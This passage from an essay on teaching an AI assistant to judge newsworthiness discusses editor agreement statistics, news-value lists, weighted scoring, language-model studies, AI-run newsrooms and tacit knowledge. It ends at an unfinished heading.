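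Much of this change probably reflects the news rather than his judgment. The country was now at war in Vietnam, two trials that week got heavy coverage across the continent, and stories about storms in Texas made up a third of Friday's wire copy. To measure an editor's consistency, Snider would have had to give Mr. Gates the same dispatches twice. Glen Bleske's later replication, with an editor he called Ms. Gates, doesn't measure consistency either, because both the news and the editor were different.

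### Why recent figures are so far apart

Two recent projects with language models measured agreement directly and got very different results. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, rated possible story leads to test an automated filter. Spangher, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences*, had journalists compare articles to check a model trained on homepages.

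| | Hagar and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three of the researchers | Three professional journalists |
| Material | 75 examples of newsrooms using AI | 100 pairs of New York Times articles |
| Task | Rate each from 1 to 5 | Choose one article from each pair |
| Kappa | 0.03 to 0.29 | About 0.6 |

Part of the gap probably comes from the scale. Standard kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Suppose one editor rates four stories 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter editor rates the same stories 4, 3, 2 and 1. They never give the same score, so their kappa is −0.23. But they put the stories in the same order, so they would agree on which story is more newsworthy in all six possible pairs.

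For the same reason, we can't tell from the low kappas exactly how high a model could have scored in Hagar and colleagues' test. Their models' ratings had correlations of 0.23 to 0.52 with the average of the three human ratings. If each person's reliability was 0.25, the ceiling was 0.71, and the best model's correlation was nearly three quarters of that. However, reliability in that calculation is a correlation between ratings, which can be much higher than a kappa that counts only exact matches.

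The Times's house style may have helped the journalists who compared its articles to agree. One of them had worked there, and the others surely knew the paper, so they could have agreed on what the Times would put first without agreeing on what matters most. The leads that Hagar and his colleagues rated didn't come from a single paper.

Agreement also depends on how easy the pairs are to judge. Those leads all concerned one narrow subject, so many of them were probably about equally newsworthy, whereas a pair of Times articles might include a war report and a recipe. If each article in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, a kappa of 0.6 means that two journalists agree on 80 percent of the pairs. They might agree on about 80 percent of every kind of pair. Or half the pairs might be so easy that everyone agrees, while the journalists agree on only 60 percent of the other half, which is a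 kappa of 0.2.

Spangher and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 100 pairs, so it is hard to tell which is closer to the truth. They also write elsewhere that they used no human annotators to assess newsworthiness, which is hard to reconcile with this experiment. A similar doubt applies to a 1969 study, summarized in Okigbo's *Gatekeeping in the Nigerian Press*, in which James Buckalew found 12 television editors "greatly alike" in how they sorted 64 stories. Buckalew's stories covered every combination of a set of news elements, and such strong contrasts are easier to sort than a normal day's news.

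The council newsroom can get almost any agreement rate by choosing which pairs of stories its editors compare. They will agree that the police settlement is more newsworthy than the road-salt contract, so pairs like that raise the rate. The useful pairs are near the cutoff for coverage, such as the liquor license and the water rates, because the assistant's ranking of those stories will change what the paper covers.

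### Noise and stable differences

The ceiling calculation treated everything personal in an editor's rating as one thing. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide it up in *Noise* (2021). One judge may be harsher than another on all cases, or only on certain kinds. The same judge may also decide the same case differently on another day. They call all of this variation noise when it is unwanted. Here, as before, "noise" means only the day-to-day variation.

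Gieber's editors differed in all these ways. One sifted the wire carefully and used little of it, while another mainly tried to send the printers as much copy as possible. An editor with three decades on the desk favored stories about railroads, and another favored stories about accidents. An editor who had lost interest in the job sometimes filled inside pages with one piece of wire copy after another, regardless of news value, so a story's chances of getting into his newspaper could depend on when it came in.

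To separate noise from stable differences between editors, the newsroom has to give them some of the same stories again, perhaps a month later, when they have forgotten their earlier ratings. Suppose two editors' ratings have a correlation of 0.25, and each editor's ratings on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.60. Then 25 percent of the variance is shared judgment, 35 percent is stable personal judgment, and 40 percent is noise. Without the second round, the newsroom would know only that 75 percent was not shared, and could not tell whether its editors held different views or were just inconsistent.

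The ceiling also depends on which part of the split a model learns. A model that learned everything stable about one editor, including the railroads, could reach a correlation of √0.60, or about 0.77, with that editor's next set of ratings. A perfect model of the shared judgment would reach only 0.50. A model that learned the tastes of three particular editors could reach about 0.86 against their average, above the 0.71 calculated earlier. A newsroom that wants the shared judgment should therefore test its assistant against editors who did not help train it.

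Some evidence suggests that a model can improve on a person just by being more consistent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same test scores. But Goldberg could check accuracy only because he had independent diagnoses of the patients, and newsrooms have no equivalent record of which stories were newsworthy.

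### Whether agreement shows skill

Editors who agree may share a well-founded judgment, or they may be copying one another. Dimmick (1974), in *The Gate-Keeper*, argues that journalists are often unsure what is news and decide by looking at what others treat as news. He cites a survey in which a quarter of wire editors admitted that the agencies' budgets (their lists of the day's main stories) were decisive, and a study that found all three American television networks carefully monitoring The New York Times. Smaller papers also followed the front pages of larger ones.

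If Dimmick is right, the agreement among Gieber's editors on budget stories is weak evidence of shared judgment, because the AP had told all of them which stories were important. Those stories may also have been easy to judge. The editors disagreed about the stories they had to judge for themselves.

In a joint paper, Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who focused on how it succeeds, accept consensus among professionals as a sign of expertise only if there is evidence that it reflects objective success. They conclude that people develop trustworthy intuitions when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

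Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Sick infants show early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick infants. But experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because nobody can predict such events. A review by James Shanteau listed livestock judges and grain inspectors as having real expertise and stockbrokers and court judges as performing poorly, but news editors were not on either list.

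Editors arguably meet both conditions. They get plenty of practice, and council business repeats from year to year. Some decisions also have visible results within weeks, as when residents crowd into a hearing or a rival paper gets the story first. The editor who says that the police settlement "smells" may have learned from dozens of earlier settlements that councils tend to approve embarrassing ones without discussion. If that pattern is real, the editor can use it well without being able to describe it.

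The case against is mainly about feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback has to be immediate and accurate for expertise to develop, but editors hear mostly about the stories they run. Usually nobody complains if the paper ignores the liquor license, because nobody knows about it. Putting it on the front page gets people talking, which seems to prove that it belonged there.

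Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lessons. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. An editor's choices can be self-confirming in a similar way.

Gieber's sixteen editors also knew little about their readers. Two said they could only guess about them, and only four editors were active in civic affairs. Editors now have far more data about readers, but most of it records clicks, which depend partly on where editors place each story.

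Kahneman and Klein expect most professionals to be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Editors are probably similar. They may well be skilled at predicting which agenda items will cause an uproar or which stories readers will open, because they can find out whether they were right. But no later event will settle whether the license deserved the third place more than the water rates did. Editors who agree about that share a view of what the paper is for, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of skill.

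The newsroom can improve the feedback on the parts that do have answers. Each month, it could pick a few rejected items at random and have a reporter spend an hour on each. If the reporter finds that the council member's brother got his license ahead of ten earlier applicants, the editors will learn of a mistake they would otherwise have missed.

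## Writing the criteria down

Once the newsroom knows how far its editors agree, the easiest way to teach the assistant is to give it a written list of criteria for newsworthiness. The editors could draft one in an afternoon, but scholars have been drafting such lists since the 1960s and still disagree about what belongs on them and how much each item should count.

### Lists of news values

The best-known list comes from the Norwegian peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, who worried that newspapers gave readers a distorted picture of other countries. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), they compared events to radio signals, which a listener is more likely to notice if they are strong, clear and close to what the listener expects. They derived the list's twelve factors from this comparison and some assumptions about Western culture. They then examined how four Norwegian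 newspapers had covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus.

| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds at the pace at which the outlet publishes, as a murder does and a slow trend doesn't |
| Threshold | it is large, or suddenly gets larger |
| Unambiguity | its meaning is clear |
| Meaningfulness | it is culturally close to the audience or affects them |
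| Consonance | it fits what people expect or want to happen |
| Unexpectedness | it is rare or surprising |
| Continuity | it has already been in the news |
| Composition | it balances the other stories of the day |
| Elite nations | it involves powerful countries |
| Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
| Personification | a reporter can tell it as the actions of individuals |
| Negativity | it is bad |

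To resolve the apparent contradiction between consonance and unexpectedness, Galtung and Ruge argued that an event should be surprising within the range of things the audience understands and expects. An unusually bitter budget vote qualifies because residents expect the council to argue about money. An unprecedented change to the format of the minutes is also unexpected, but it falls outside that range.

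Galtung and Ruge also proposed how the factors combine. Their additivity hypothesis is that the more factors an event satisfies, the more likely it is to become news. Their complementarity hypothesis is that an event weak on one factor has to be strong on another to become news. For example, a newspaper might score events from 0 to 5 on closeness and from 0 to 5 on the eminence of the people involved, and print every event with a total of at least 6. A nearby event that scores 5 for closeness needs only 1 for eminence, so it can involve ordinary people. A distant event that scores 1 for closeness needs 5 for eminence, so it has to involve someone like a president. Readers would conclude that events in distant countries rarely involve ordinary people, even though the editor applied the same rule to every event.

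They expected more distortion after selection. Newspapers play up whatever made an event newsworthy, and everyone who passes the story along does the same.

In 2001 Harcup and O'Neill tried to apply the twelve factors to everyday coverage in three British national newspapers, but had difficulty. Reporters try to write clearly, so nobody can tell from a finished story whether the event was unambiguous. "Elite people" put politicians and pop stars in one group, although papers cover them for different reasons. Many stories were cheerful or frivolous, and some hardly concerned an event. Harcup and O'Neill therefore proposed ten values of their own: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-up, and the newspaper's own agenda, which may be political or commercial.

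*What Is News? News Values Revisited (Again)* (2017) revised the list, based on a study of newspapers' main stories and the stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter. It added five values. Exclusivity, which Schultz had observed in the Danish newsroom, covers stories that an outlet has first or alone. Conflict covers arguments, strikes and fights, and drama covers rescues, sieges and trials. The last two, audio-visuals and shareability, reflect the move online, where a story benefits from striking video and from readers who pass it on.

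Several of the newer values depend on circumstances outside the event. The swim team's proclamation gains a point for audio-visuals only because the coach sent a photograph. Exclusivity depends on what rival papers know, so an assistant that reads only the agenda can't score the liquor license for it, however clearly the editors define the term.

### Features and weights

Even a complete list of criteria doesn't determine how to rank stories. Two editors can both value impact and surprise but put the same two stories in opposite orders because they weigh those criteria differently.

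The two-component theory of news selection deals with this by separating the features of an event from the weight that a newsroom gives each feature. In its simplest form, a story's newsworthiness is a weighted sum:

newsworthiness = (weight of impact × impact) + (weight of surprise × surprise) + …

On the council agenda, the 9 percent rise in water rates might score 4 for impact and 1 for surprise, since everyone expected it. The liquor license for the council member's brother might score 2 for impact and 4 for surprise.

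| Story | Impact | Surprise | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: water rates | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| B: liquor license | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

An editor who gives impact a weight of 0.7 will put the water rates first, while one who weights both features equally will put the license first, even though they agree on every fact and score. The order flips at an impact weight of 0.6, where both stories total 2.8. Editors with weights of 0.55 and 0.65 would therefore also disagree, though they would notice little difference between their general views.

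In *Predicting News Decisions* (2006), the German communication researchers Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Simone Christine Ehmig tested the theory by checking whether features and weights together could predict journalists' choices, and reported that they could. This supports the idea that editors behave roughly as if they were adding up weighted features, but it is weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. If an editor picks the water rates over the license, we learn only that the editor's weight for impact is above 0.6. We learn even less from most pairs of stories, because one story scores higher on both features and wins under any weights.

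The scores matter as much as the weights. If someone scores the impact of the water rates at 3 instead of 4, their total under the first set of weights drops from 3.1 to 2.4, and the license ranks higher. The newsroom therefore needs a reliable way to score each feature before it is worth arguing whether impact should count for 0.6 or 0.7.

In a sum, enough strength on one feature can also always make up for weakness on another. That is reasonable for impact and surprise, but not for truth, since no amount of impact justifies printing a false story. The sum can only include features that someone has listed. The colleague who wanted the license on the front page argued, without mentioning surprise, that a local paper should watch for favors. To represent that argument, the newsroom would have to add a third feature and agree on its weight.

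### Criteria in a language model's instructions

With a language model, a newsroom can write its criteria as ordinary sentences in a prompt and ask for a score, instead of turning the criteria into numbers by hand. Hagar and colleagues did this for a reporter who covers newsrooms' use of generative AI. They collected 63 trade articles describing 144 uses of the technology, drafted a prompt, looked at where it failed on some of the articles, and rewrote it.

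In the final version, a lead is newsworthy if it is relevant to contemporary issues, could affect many people, could cause controversy, and makes sense to a general audience. The prompt tells the model to count the last criterion twice as heavily as the others. As a guide, it also suggests asking whether the lead is true, new, interesting and important. The model then scores the lead from 1 to 5.

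Hagar and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on the 75 leads that three of the researchers had rated by hand. The models had to find the leads in 20 articles and then score them.

| Model | Leads found (of 75) | False alarms | Exact match with the average human rating | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 7 | 44% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 65 | 2 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 11 | 16% | 72% |
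| GPT-4o | 51 | 7 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 24 | 37% | 80% |

The newest of these models dates from August 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the table is a poor guide to what a current model would do with the same prompt.

Even o4-mini's 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the human averages lay close together. Their standard deviation, which can be calculated from the reported errors, was only about two thirds of a point. If the averages followed a bell curve, a program that gave every lead the same middling score, without reading any of them, would have been within one point about 86 percent of the time. Its squared error would also have been smaller than that of any of the five models. But such a program couldn't rank the leads, whereas the models' scores rose and fell with the human ones to some extent. Part of the models' error came from scoring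 everything too high, which matters little to a newsroom that only wants the best leads at the top.

Hagar and colleagues then ran the system with o3 for a week, producing 274 leads from 89 articles. The reporter, who was also one of the researchers, checked a random sample of 20. The model's score matched the reporter's exactly for 27 percent of the leads checked and came within one point for 47 percent. These percentages fit 4 and 7 leads out of 15, so some of the 20 probably lacked a usable pair of ratings. With so few leads, the true rate of exact matches could be anywhere from about 8 to 55 percent. The highest agreement a model could reach is also lower with one person's ratings than with an average of three people's.

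The system was more useful as a filter than one would expect from these numbers. The reporter also gave a 4 or higher to half the leads the system scored that highly, and three of those were new to the reporter, who follows the subject for a living. A typical run took 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

The model overrated vague leads, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter wouldn't pursue without far more detail. It underrated plain uses of the technology that had changed how a newsroom worked. The prompt may partly explain these mistakes. Two of its four criteria concern what a lead could do, and none requires that anything has happened yet. It also gives double weight to how easily a general audience can understand a lead, and vague descriptions are easy to understand. A model that followed these instructions perfectly might well overrate the same leads, so a stronger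 model might not fix the problem.

The reporter listed what the leads lacked: case studies, a business model, technical specifics, the scope and timing of the project, and people to call. The newsroom could add all of that to the next draft of the prompt. But the researchers had already refined the prompt through several rounds and still left out concreteness, which their own reporter looked for in every lead. That criterion apparently stayed tacit until the model produced leads that didn't meet it.

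### Two guides for the same four criteria

Europe's public broadcasters wrote two versions of their criteria for choosing which news stories to promote, one for people and one for language models. The broadcasters share stories through a news exchange called A European Perspective, which takes in about 2,000 a day. A committee of mostly senior editors began developing the four criteria in 2022. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) describes how the European Broadcasting Union tested whether language models could apply them.

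| Criterion | Stories that rank high | Reliability of the editors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | explain an important issue with expert analysis based on facts | 0.94 |
| Cross-border relevance | matter to a broad European audience | 0.89 |
| Diversity | cover under-reported communities and add new voices | 0.79 |
| Forward-looking | show constructive approaches to universal problems | 0.75 |

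The editors got short definitions because the committee trusted experienced journalists to fill in the rest. The guide for the models is much longer and settles questions that the short definitions leave open. Under this guide, for example, Italian speakers in Switzerland count as a linguistic minority, and an article credited only to a news agency doesn't count as the work of a specialist journalist.

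Both groups awarded points one at a time, up to five per criterion. Under the in-depth analysis criterion, a story earned one point each for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources, and broader insights. This is reasonable, since a story with all five is probably deeper than one with two.

The same method changes the meaning of diversity. A story earns one point for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, one for a disadvantaged age group or a disability, one for a gender or sexual minority, one for personal testimony, and one for explaining the community's vulnerability. Even an excellent report on Sami reindeer herders can score no more than 3, unless the herders also belong to another of the listed groups. The score therefore depends on how many categories the community falls into, although the short definition of diversity is attention to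 a neglected community. Models tended to score diversity lower than the editors did. Mel and Noir suspect that the models missed implicit signs of diversity, but the models may also have counted the points more literally.

For the test, 27 editors rated some or all of 30 randomly chosen articles, which the broadcasters had translated into English. The reliability figures in the table are high because they describe the average of many editors' ratings. Mel and Noir had to exclude editors with incomplete ratings from that calculation. If 15 remained, the averaging formula given earlier implies that a single editor's reliability was about 0.5 for in-depth analysis and only about 0.16 for forward-looking stories. Editors also differed a lot in strictness. For diversity, one gave an average of 0.18 points and another gave 3.2.

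Eight models rated the same articles, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that are all now out of date. Qwen and Mistral Nemo each put four of the editors' top five articles in their own top five. (The paper gives this overlap as 75 percent, but its list of the articles shows four out of five.) Five articles drawn at random would include fewer than one of the editors' top five on average, so four is well above what chance would predict. The differences between models are less reliable. Mistral's large model matched only two articles while its small one matched four, but with only five places in each list, that gap could easily be chance.

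Editors can use these criteria to choose among stories that journalists have already written, but the criteria are much less useful for deciding what to write about. On the evening when the newsroom has to decide whether to send someone to look into the liquor license, it is one line on an agenda, with no sources, expert or testimony. It would score close to zero for in-depth analysis.

### Detecting one news value at a time

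A newsroom could have software detect each news value separately and then weight the values itself, instead of asking the software for an overall judgment. For *The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values*, Andersen, at the University of Southern Denmark, trained classifiers to detect these values in Danish news. She used the nine values on Bednarek and Caple's list (consonance, eliteness, impact, negativity, personalization, proximity, superlativeness, timeliness and unexpectedness), added positivity, and divided the ten into 62 subcategories. Unexpectedness, for instance, includes contrast, discovery and expressions of surprise.

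Andersen first labeled about 160,000 sentences with hand-written rules that matched particular words and patterns. The classifiers trained on these labels had a precision above 98 percent, but they had only learned the patterns in the rules. She then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rate sentences from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted each subcategory, which produced about 59,000 ratings of some 9,600 sentences. On a sample of 700 sentences, Claude's ratings correlated at 0.69 with a human annotator's. The new classifiers therefore largely imitate Claude's reading of the definitions, and a good score mostly means that a classifier agrees with Claude.

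Unexpectedness was the easiest news value to detect, and eliteness was the hardest. Andersen hid individual words to see which ones mattered and found that the unexpectedness classifier often relied on a single word, such as *omvendt* ("conversely") or *overraskelse* ("surprise"). This usually worked, but one of the ten sentences it ranked as most unexpected said that the novelist Tsitsi Dangarembga was *not* surprised by a verdict.

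For eliteness, the classifier spread its attention over many words. The sentence it most confidently labeled "media elite" was about a senior researcher commenting on a murder. Andersen suggests that recognizing status takes background knowledge that a single sentence doesn't supply. She also gives a simpler explanation for part of the result, which is that the classifier was scored on only 12 examples of media elites, compared with 63 of political elites.

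A German study casts more doubt on the idea that eliteness is inherently hard to identify. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for News Values Analysis*, Cheema, Azimi and colleagues prompted three open models to mark passages that expressed eliteness, timeliness, geographical proximity, or a positive or negative tone. They compared the models' labels with those of two human annotators on 20 articles, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model marks most of the right passages and few wrong ones. With two worked examples in the prompt, the best model, Qwen2, scored 0.64 and 0.72 against the two annotators for eliteness, about as well as for any other value. But Qwen2 had a simpler task than Andersen's classifiers, because it only had to notice influential people and organizations, not sort elites into six types.

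The worked examples helped a lot. Without them, Qwen2 scored 0.21 and 0.29 for eliteness, and Llama-3 scored zero for both timeliness and proximity. Llama-3 can surely recognize a place name, but the models also had to return particular stretches of text in a fixed format. They probably learned from the examples what an answer should look like as well as what the values meant.

The two annotators, who both had a background in computer science, didn't agree very well either. Their average kappa was 0.41, ranging from 0.13 on one article to 0.76 on another. This limits what we can conclude from the F1 scores, since on timeliness Qwen2 scored 0.67 against one annotator and 0.43 against the other. Splitting newsworthiness into simpler parts doesn't remove the disagreement if people also disagree about the parts.

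All these classifiers take finished news stories as input, which is a problem if Galtung and Ruge were right that newspapers play up whatever made an event newsworthy. A reporter writes "in a surprising move" after deciding that the move was news, but the council's clerk writes "Approval of settlement, $310,000", so a classifier that looks for words like "surprise" will find nothing. To identify the settlement as unexpected, the assistant has to compare it with what the council normally pays and how it normally lists such items.

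### Outlets that run on written rules

As of 2026, some news sites have gone further and let AI agents choose and publish stories under written rules. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of about 30 outlets built around AI in this way. These outlets differ in how much of the news judgment is in the rules.

At RuntimeWire, an American technology site, very little news judgment seems to be written down. Its founder, Ryan Merket, spotted a disclosure by OpenAI about rogue AI agents in the transcript of a conference talk and fed it to his system. The site published a story about six minutes later, three hours before Wired. But Merket had already decided that the disclosure was news. The rules he described to Kahn concern evidence. The system holds a story if the account is thin, or if nobody can verify it or attribute a central fact.

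The Italian site Redazione Zero has no one in that position. Every morning, two agents, one using Anthropic's models and one using OpenAI's, gather news independently. The system then selects and writes stories under a public charter, and separate AI verifiers can block an article. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, writes the rules but doesn't choose or approve stories before they appear. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that readers can challenge an article and get a reply within 48 hours, and that Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections.

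The charter's firmest rules are prohibitions. The site publishes no crime or court news and no medical advice or dosages, and it must never make a minor identifiable. Salmeri told Kahn that the hardest rules "sit exactly where my responsibility is greatest". They are meant to prevent harm he would have to answer for, and have little to do with newsworthiness. The ban on court news might rule out the council agenda's police settlement, which both editors put first, but someone would have to decide whether a council vote on a lawsuit counts as court news.

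A ban also doesn't determine how to rank the remaining items. If the charter removes the settlement, the models still have to choose among nine others. Redazione Zero has an AI editor write a daily editorial explaining the choices, which readers can dispute. But the explanation may not match what drove the selection, as with White's reason for trimming Pegler's columns.

Moj Kraj, a Croatian site that covers more than 124 localities, uses a score instead. Abu-Fadel reports that its developer, Tihomir Jauk, has the system rate each draft on several factors, including neutrality, and that only 20 to 30 of about 100 drafts a day pass the threshold. This can select well-made articles, but neutrality is a property of the writing, so a neutral account of the road-salt contract would get full marks for it.

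AlaskaNews comes closest to having a written list of news values. *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the twin entrepreneurs Lee and Lucas Brown are behind its agent, Walter. When Nat Herz interviewed Walter, its answers included a list of "news signals", which Chua quotes. The list covers decisions and votes, deadlines, spending, changes in the law, instructions for public safety, conflict, "named people" and the communities that an event affects. People also send Walter tips and suggest angles. The list comes from Walter's description of itself, and a language model's account of how it works isn't always accurate, so the list may differ from the instructions its developers wrote.

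Taken at face value, the signals overlap with the scholarly lists. Conflict appears in Harcup and O'Neill's 2017 version, and "named people" resembles personification. But nothing indicates how much weight each signal gets. Herz also asked about the politics of the site's founders, one of whom is the Republican governor's spokesman. Publishing the list wouldn't settle that question, because a system could use the same list and still favor the governor by giving more weight to some kinds of spending or conflict than to others.

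Walter can do without weights because a website has plenty of room. It has published thousands of articles since its launch earlier this year, and Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026) mentions one on Juneau's new summer sales tax and another on a man ticketed for killing a bull moose out of season. All ten items on the council agenda involve a decision, and most also involve spending, a legal change or an affected community. Walter could write up all ten, but the list of criteria wouldn't help a newsroom with space for only three stories choose among them.

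## Why stated criteria do not settle every case

When a written list of criteria produces a bad ranking of the council's agenda, editors can add a rule, but the new rule may misrank other items. Suppose the editors have told an assistant that takes instructions literally to rank high anything costly that the council plans to approve without discussion. Every year it puts the road-salt contract near the top, so they add an exception for routine renewals. Then the council quietly renews a contract with a paving company under investigation for fraud, and the assistant ranks it near the bottom. The editors can add an exception to the exception, but they may have to keep adding more as new cases come up.

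A familiar argument in philosophy holds that they won't:

1. Experts judge by more than they can state.
2. Applying a rule takes judgment.
3. A further rule for applying the first one also takes judgment to apply.
4. So no finite list of rules captures an expert's skill.

### Rules do not apply themselves

In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) include people who can ride a bicycle but can't say how they keep their balance. Polanyi argues that when we attend to a whole, we rely on details we aren't attending to, and if we focus on one of them, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. An editor who sees at once that the police settlement "smells" may be relying on its wording, size and place on the agenda without examining any of them separately.

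This premise isn't enough, because somebody else may be able to state what the expert can't. Linguists, for example, have written down the rule behind the order of adjectives in "a big red ball".

The rest of the argument comes largely from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) imagines a good chess player telling a bad one every rule and maxim he can think of. The bad player memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Giving him a rule for choosing maxims won't help if he can't tell when that rule applies. Hertzberg explains in *Acting Automatically* (2023) that following instructions is itself a skill, so if every skill required instructions, we would need an infinite series of them.

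The newsroom will run into the same difficulty if it tells its assistant to give a high rank to items that would surprise residents. To apply this criterion, the assistant has to know what residents expect. The editors might add that residents expect the council to do what it did last year. But that doesn't settle whether the council is doing what it did last year if it renews the salt contract with the same supplier at twice the price.

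In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to write a series by adding 2. He does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote before fits his understanding of the rule as well as it fits the teacher's. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it. At some point, people with the same training just go on in the same way.

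These examples support the second and third premises, but the conclusion is too strong. Ryle thought that principles govern a skilled performance and that they can always, in theory, be stated. But he argued that a person could know the stated principles and still lack the skill.

A computer can also apply some rules without any judgment. For example, it can sort the agenda by dollar amount if someone supplies the amounts. But an editor still has to judge whether that order is any good, and it would put the liquor license near the bottom. If the assistant is a language model, the editors can use a richer word in their rules, such as "surprise". The model can apply such a rule only because it has learned from a vast amount of text how people use the word, and nobody wrote that knowledge down as a rule.

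The history of AI fits this reading. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing experts and turning their answers into code. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that these systems failed because they followed rules mechanically, while people know when breaking a rule is legitimate. Newer systems learn from human language instead. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins considers this much closer to how people learn.

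### What the Danish journalists left unsaid

Experts leave things unsaid for different reasons, and Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds accordingly.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realize that someone else needs to hear it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above an electrode, which kept one wire short. The importance of the short wire became common knowledge only later, and after that anyone could write it down.

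Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle describe this too, even if the description doesn't help a cyclist balance.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A martial artist could win a fight with a baseball bat, but it wouldn't be a right move, because what counts as right depends on the community. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He adds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, so an editor can't tell from a gut feeling which kind produced it.

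Judging newsworthiness probably involves little somatic knowledge, since an editor who could only read and type could still do most of the job, although one editor Schultz interviewed in Denmark described the news criteria as "part of your spinal cord". It is harder to say how much of the remaining tacit knowledge is collective and how much has simply not been put into words.

Schultz observed two national broadcasters, DR and TV 2, for three months and recorded more than 30 interviews. The journalists knew five criteria by heart: timeliness, relevance, identification (closeness to the audience), conflict and sensation. Yet they rarely mentioned them at work. One editor said the criteria weren't a checklist. A reporter found them useful in editorial conferences, for discussing with the editor why they were doing a story at all. So the journalists seem to have used the criteria partly to defend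 their choices rather than to make them.

At one DR conference, the editors had a finished story about gas stations closing in small towns and considered saving it for the weekend. They also wanted to cover a new shopping center early, because the newspapers were going to write about it at the weekend. Exclusivity explains both decisions and timeliness doesn't, since no other outlet had either story yet. The editors left this criterion unspoken, but it is relational tacit knowledge because Schultz could name it in one word and the broadcasters could add it to their list.

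However, the same list included a story about a rise in car thefts, taken from that morning's paper. Exclusivity apparently mattered a great deal for the shopping center and hardly at all for the thefts, and Schultz found no rule for when it matters. In her view, newsworthiness depends on how a story relates to the day's other stories, what rival outlets have, and who in the room proposes it. Knowledge of what is newsworthy looks much more like collective knowledge, because it changes daily with what a group has read and discussed.

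The study can't prove that the journalists' tacit knowledge is collective, since a longer study might have found a rule for the car thefts as well. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects to the category more generally, arguing that Collins's evidence concerns only social interaction and doesn't show anything collective behind it. But even if Turner is right, someone who wants to learn what the Danish journalists know will need access to their interactions.

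### Reading the news without attending the meeting

A system trained on published stories doesn't have that access. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of building their detectors. One respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, they noticed something off about the style, and they considered attacks on relativity out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking with other specialists, while language models learn mostly from writing and don't take part in those conversations.

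At the Danish conference, somebody suggested a story about stress among women, and the reporters and editors responded with silence, which signaled that the idea had little news value. If DR never ran the story, its archive contains no trace of the suggestion. A system that learned only from the archive couldn't distinguish an idea the newsroom had rejected from one nobody had thought of.

This is a problem of access, which more records might solve but better reasoning alone won't. Several of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's thin publication record, are easy to check in writing. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text, but they worry that it would also dismiss radical new ideas. They can imagine placing a model among the experts to learn from their talk, but doubt whether that would be enough, since Collins spent 45 years among these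 physicists and still lacks a physicist's general training.

A newsroom could give its assistant recordings of every editorial conference, and with enough of them the assistant might learn that an idea followed by silence rarely gets on the air. It still wouldn't get the complaints about last week's front page that editors hear from angry residents in the supermarket.

### A policy that the expert cannot state

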